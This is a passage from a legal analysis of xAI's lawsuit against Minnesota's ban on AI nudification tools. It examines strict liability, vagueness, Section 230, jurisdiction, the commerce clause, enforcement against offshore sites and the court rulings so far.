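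*Counterman* was a criminal case about a man's own messages, whereas the ban imposes civil liability for what users do with a tool. *Smith v. California* (1959) is closer because it involved sellers' liability for other people's work. The Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents, because they would then sell only books they had inspected. *Smith* was also a criminal case, but the Court has required proof of fault in many civil defamation suits too, so the First Amendment could still require it here even though the liability is civil.

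Ellison responds that xAI knows how to identify and count illegal uses of Grok Imagine and cannot "play the proverbial ostrich" about the consequences of its own technology. He does not deny that the ban imposes strict liability. He also does not argue that a company that tried to block a use has not "allowed" it, although that reading would protect careful companies.

This is a good argument that xAI was careless, but the ban does not require proof of carelessness. If xAI's record is as bad as Ellison says, he could probably win under a law that required such proof. Strict liability is common for defective products, and Ellison cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims over an AI chatbot. That comparison is useful only if the court in this case also accepts that an image generator is a product and not a means of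 expression.

Minnesota's legislators have written narrower laws about deepfakes. The election law applies only to a person who "knows or reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake, and only if the person depicted did not consent. Maye Quade has said it also requires intent to injure the candidate and influence an election, and called its limits "very, very narrow criteria". Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* criticises the legislature for ignoring the state Supreme Court's "clear roadmap" to a law that would survive strict scrutiny, probably a reference to the court's decision in *Casillas* on private sexual images.

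### Unclear wording

Vagueness and overbreadth are separate complaints. The objection to "inner thigh," which is clear enough, is that it covers too much. The technical-skill exemption may cover the right tools, but it is vague, so a company can't easily tell whether its own product qualifies.

Legislators wrote the exemption after Wayne Unger asked for more clarity, but it leaves doubt about programs that combine manual brushes with automatic fill. Using one takes some skill, but it is unclear whether that skill is "substantial". The statute refers to a creator "directing, shaping, or controlling" the output, while the House summary by legislative staff members Davis and Pampuch uses the stricter "directing and controlling". The summary has no legal force, and its writers may only have been abbreviating.

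The term "identifiable" is also hard to apply in advance, because a company's software cannot determine whether a woman would recognise herself in an image, perhaps by a tattoo or birthmark.

Yet xAI's complaint has only one count, under the First Amendment. It has no separate vagueness claim, which would normally rest on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The company can still argue that unclear wording will lead services to block lawful images to be safe. But unless xAI amends the complaint, the court is unlikely to strike down the ban simply for being unclear.

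### What xAI has to prove

To decide a facial challenge, a court must first work out what the law covers, then determine which applications violate the First Amendment and compare them with the rest. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent disputes over Florida and Texas social-media laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. xAI's facial challenge can succeed only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial in relation to the legitimate ones. According to Ellison, federal appeals courts have repeatedly found since *Moody* that challengers failed to show this at the preliminary-injunction stage.

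Ellison lists child sexual abuse material, obscenity and "revenge porn" as plainly constitutional applications of the ban. "Revenge porn" is a less certain example than he suggests, because the law upheld in *Casillas* was narrower than the ban.

xAI could avoid much of the counting if a court decided that the ban's strict liability makes every application unconstitutional. *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which Ellison cites to show that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court said in that decision that even criminal liability for child pornography requires some proof of the defendant's state of mind. It did not say what a civil penalty requires.

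Ellison's figures are incomplete. His office told the judge that around 95% of deepfakes are nonconsensual and explicit, The Next Web reported, which is close to RAINN's figure. But a count of explicit images leaves out the swimwear and bare chests that xAI is complaining about, and a figure for all deepfakes may not hold for Grok. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in Grok's first 11 days of image editing, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The state can most easily defend restricting those 23,000, but they are less than 1% of the total. The estimate does not show how many of the others depicted real people who had not consented.

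xAI bears the burden of proof but has offered no figures for the lawful images that the ban would block. Instead, it told the court that Grok Imagine produces "many" protected images and a "wide range" of everyday ones. Some of its examples, such as colouring pages and restored family photographs, are lawful under the ban anyway. xAI could presumably sample requests to its own service, although a sample would not show who had consented and would miss people already discouraged by its filters.

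## Whether Minnesota can enforce the ban against companies elsewhere

Few of the companies covered by the ban are likely to be based in Minnesota. To penalise one elsewhere, the state needs a court with jurisdiction over it and a law that complies with Section 230 and the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. xAI's complaint raises none of these issues and relies on the First Amendment alone.

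### Jurisdiction over a distant operator

The ban gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction if either party lives in the state, but a legislature cannot give its courts more power than the Fourteenth Amendment allows. Under the amendment, the company must have dealt with the state deliberately, and the claim must relate to those dealings. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff's own ties to a state are not enough, even if she suffers the injury there. In *Ford* (2021), it let Minnesota and Montana courts hear claims about cars that Ford had first sold elsewhere, because the company advertised, sold and serviced the same models in those states.

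A site that sells subscriptions to Minnesotans is in much the same position as Ford. If a man in Ohio uses a site with no Minnesota customers to nudify a photograph of a woman in Duluth, the case is closer to *Walden*. The statute would let her sue in Minnesota, but the court might have to dismiss her case.

Nobody appears to have objected to the ban on jurisdictional grounds. xAI would struggle to make that objection because it offers Grok to Minnesotans and chose to file its suit in the state.

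### The commerce clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read that power as also limiting state laws. The limit mainly stops states from favouring local businesses, which the ban does not do, since a developer in Minneapolis has the same duties as one in San Francisco.

The harder issue is the ban's effect on business elsewhere. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California law against selling pork from very tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the farms were in other states, so producers argued that California was regulating farming outside its borders. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, holding that a state law is not automatically invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. On that reasoning, Minnesota can set conditions on a service that a California company provides to people in Minnesota.

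*Ross* did not approve laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, relied on that distinction in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). It upheld an injunction against a Minnesota law on generic drug prices because the law controlled sales between companies in other states. The Ohio example could raise a similar problem, because the operator and the user would both be outside Minnesota and only the woman in the photograph would live there. A court could avoid this by reading the ban to cover only people who use a service in Minnesota.

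A company could also argue that the cost of running a different product in each state clearly outweighs the local benefit. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about whether courts can make that comparison and, if so, how. Nobody appears to have raised either jurisdiction or the commerce clause against this ban.

### Section 230

In March 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn raised Section 230, which protects services that carry other people's content and overrides inconsistent state laws. It has an exception for federal criminal law but no general exception for state laws about sexual images of children. Limiting the bill to real children, as she suggested, would therefore have helped with the First Amendment objection but not with Section 230.

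Section 230's protection depends on who provided the content. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a provider, so it does not protect a company that helped its user create an image.

A company could argue that the user supplies the photograph and the instruction, and that the software merely carries out the request. xAI's description of Grok's output as images "that users create" fits this argument. But the model adds a nude body that was not in the user's photograph, and that addition makes the image unlawful.

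Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI output, though an older case about a housing website favours Minnesota. In *Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the site lost its protection where it had required users to answer discriminatory questions, because it had contributed materially to the illegality. A nudification tool contributes more than that site did, because it makes the image itself. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover material an AI system generates, but the Court did not decide the point.

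Minnesota could also argue that the ban does not treat companies as publishers. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a driver's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The court reasoned that the duty to design a safe product did not depend on what anyone published. Attorney General Keith Ellison's claim that the ban regulates a tool's features would fit that reasoning, even if it does not answer the First Amendment objection.

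Section 230 is a much better defence for companies that carry other people's material. A social network that displays a nudification site's advertisement did not create the advertisement, and an app store did not create the apps it lists. The ban leaves their federal protection in place, so the state may be able to enforce the advertising clause only against whoever placed the advertisement.

In April 2025 another of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X, challenged Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, which it said would censor "wide swaths of valuable political speech", according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). X's complaint also argued that Section 230 overrides the law. X was defending posts that its users had uploaded, whereas xAI's own software makes the images in dispute here, which may be why xAI left out the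 Section 230 argument. xAI may also have wanted to avoid telling the court that the images belong entirely to its users while claiming speech rights of its own. It could still use Section 230 as a defence if Minnesota sought penalties.

### Switching the function off in Minnesota

Maye Quade said that operators outside Minnesota would have to turn nudification off for people in the state. xAI told the court that it had done this and had placed Minnesota-specific restrictions on Grok Imagine, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). The company also reported a rise of more than 10% in moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota.

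These changes show that a large company can offer a different product in one state. They also suggest that the ban affected more than the abuse xAI was already trying to block. But the 10% figure comes from xAI and does not show how many of the additional prompts were for lawful images.

Blocking by location is also imprecise. A service usually uses an internet address to infer a user's location, and a virtual private network can make a user in Minneapolis appear to be in Chicago. The company could still be liable for that user even though it tried to block Minnesotans. Even perfect blocking would not stop a man in Wisconsin from nudifying a photograph of a Minnesotan.

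xAI has strong reasons to comply. SpaceX, its parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits over Grok's images and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. A company of that size has money a court can reach and a business it wants to keep running in the United States.

The ban would be harder to enforce against the service used on the Minnesota women. CNBC reported in September 2025 that the man had used DeepSwap, a site that puts one person's face on another person's body. DeepSwap's terms gave an address in Dublin and applied Irish law, but earlier that summer the same page had referred to Hong Kong. If DeepSwap sold the man a subscription in Minnesota, a court there might well have jurisdiction. Collecting a penalty would be more difficult, because courts generally refuse to enforce penalties owed to a foreign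 government. The state would probably need to find assets in the United States. A woman with a judgment for her actual damages might have a better chance of collecting abroad.

Anonymous operators can hide too, so Ellison faces much the same difficulty with them as he describes with individual users. But there are far fewer operators than users, and they often depend on payment processors, web hosts and advertising networks that would rather avoid a legal dispute.

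San Francisco's experience suggests that enforcement against companies elsewhere can work to some extent. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular nudification sites, including companies in Britain and Estonia. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, a figure that RAINN later gave to Minnesota legislators. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. One defendant, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop operating such sites.

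That is a better result than sceptics of offshore enforcement might have expected. But some sites may have blocked only Californians, and their users may have moved to other sites, so the number of closures does not show whether people made fewer images.

The San Francisco case also complicates Minnesota's argument that it needed a new kind of law. Chiu sued under California's unfair-competition statute, relying on existing laws against deepfake pornography, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Minnesota can reply that six of the 16 sites were still running after ten months, and that its own ban would spare the state from proving some of those underlying violations. But if anonymous sites ignore the ban and it mainly changes how large general-purpose services behave, more of its burden will fall on lawful images and victims will benefit less.

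### The lawsuit so far

No court has decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment. The rulings so far concern whether Minnesota may enforce it in the meantime. A company that wants a preliminary injunction must address its chances of winning, the irreparable harm it would suffer without the injunction, the harm the injunction would do to others, and the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money awarded later could not make up for it.

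xAI sued on July 27, 2026, and two days later asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure, along with a preliminary injunction. Judge Donovan Frank refused the temporary order on July 31. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he wrote that a delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had asked the two sides to agree on an arrangement until he could hear the motion on a normal schedule, but they could not, so he set a hearing for August 19.

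Ellison compared xAI with the challengers to another Minnesota law, a ban on prediction markets that the governor signed on May 26 and that was due to take effect on the same day as the nudification ban. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, that law's opponents sued between May 19 and June 3, early enough for a judge to rule before August. xAI could also have sued sooner, although it did sue before the nudification ban took effect.

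The US Justice Department filed its statement of interest on August 18, the day before the hearing. The Next Web reported that the department gave the example of an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would not cover but Minnesota's might. The department also cited executive orders calling for one national AI standard instead of "50 discordant state ones". Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* described this as a warning about a patchwork of state rules.

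The patchwork argument is mainly about policy. An executive order cannot by itself override a state law. Congress could replace state AI laws with a national standard, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the department cited, does not regulate who may offer a nudification tool. The department made a stronger point when it compared what the two laws cover, which supports xAI's claim that Minnesota could have used narrower wording.

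Frank refused the preliminary injunction on September 4. He found no irreparable harm. In a passage quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, he wrote that he did not doubt xAI would have acted more quickly if it had "genuinely feared" such harm. xAI had warned of penalties, lost users and the cost of changing Grok, but had not shown that these losses were likely soon. Ticong reported that the changes xAI had already made for Minnesotans weakened its case. Frank also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".

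He did not rule on the First Amendment question, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and said the court would examine them fully as the case proceeded, according to MPR News. Ellison's office presented the decision as a victory for the law. It was a victory for enforcement, but it provides little support for the view that the ban is constitutional.

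Eighth Circuit decisions supported the judge's emphasis on harm. Ellison cited *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), in which that court reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed harm from a likely First Amendment violation, and required a separate finding of harm. That requirement is a problem for xAI because its most concrete losses are financial. Minnesotans who cannot make lawful images lose something money would not easily replace, but Ellison says xAI cannot represent them.

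*Kohls v. Ellison*, about Minnesota's election-deepfake law, was another obstacle. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of an injunction to Mary Franson, a state legislator, because she had waited 16 months to sue. It also held that Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, lacked standing. The court did not decide whether the election law was constitutional. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, it said it "does not sit to dispense guidance" on questions it did not need to answer, and that Franson's delay would not prevent her from seeking a permanent injunction later.

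xAI's delay was much shorter. Franson sued long after the election law had taken effect, and had voted for it herself, while xAI sued before it faced any penalties. *Kohls* therefore establishes that delay can defeat a request for an injunction, but not that three months is too long. Nor does either case suggest that Minnesota's deepfake laws will survive a full trial.

xAI filed a notice of appeal on the day Frank ruled. It then asked him to suspend enforcement during the appeal, and he refused for the same reasons, Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on September 9. By September 16 the company had taken that request to the Eighth Circuit, according to Carmenaty (2026), in *xAI Continuing To Try To Block Minnesota’s New AI “Nudification” Law*. It disputed Frank's finding of delay and told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous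 protections" against nudified images of real people.

The Eighth Circuit granted the injunction on October 2. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported from CBS Minnesota's coverage. The judges may have thought that xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, or disagreed with Frank about the delay, or both. Since courts normally consider the likelihood of success before suspending a law, the order is a modestly encouraging sign for xAI, but it does not set a precedent on any of the company's arguments.

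### Who the pause protects

The order probably protects only xAI, although news reports do not make this clear. xAI is the only plaintiff, and Frank described its original motion as a request to bar enforcement "against xAI". In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not give broader relief than the plaintiff needs. News reports generally described the order as a pause of the whole law. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story, said it "put the law on hold". If the order protects only xAI, Ellison can still seek penalties from DeepSwap or any other operator.

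The order may not protect xAI completely either. The company sued only the attorney general, and an injunction ordinarily binds only the parties and those who act with them, so a woman nudified with Grok could probably still sue xAI for damages under the ban. Courts also have not settled whether a state can collect penalties for what a company did during an injunction that a higher court later lifts. Both risks give xAI a reason to keep its Minnesota restrictions in place during the appeal.

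After the October order, the state said it would keep defending the law. Coverage of the order did not include a response from Maye Quade. By early December 2026, there were no reports of a decision in the appeal or a ruling on Ellison's motion to dismiss.
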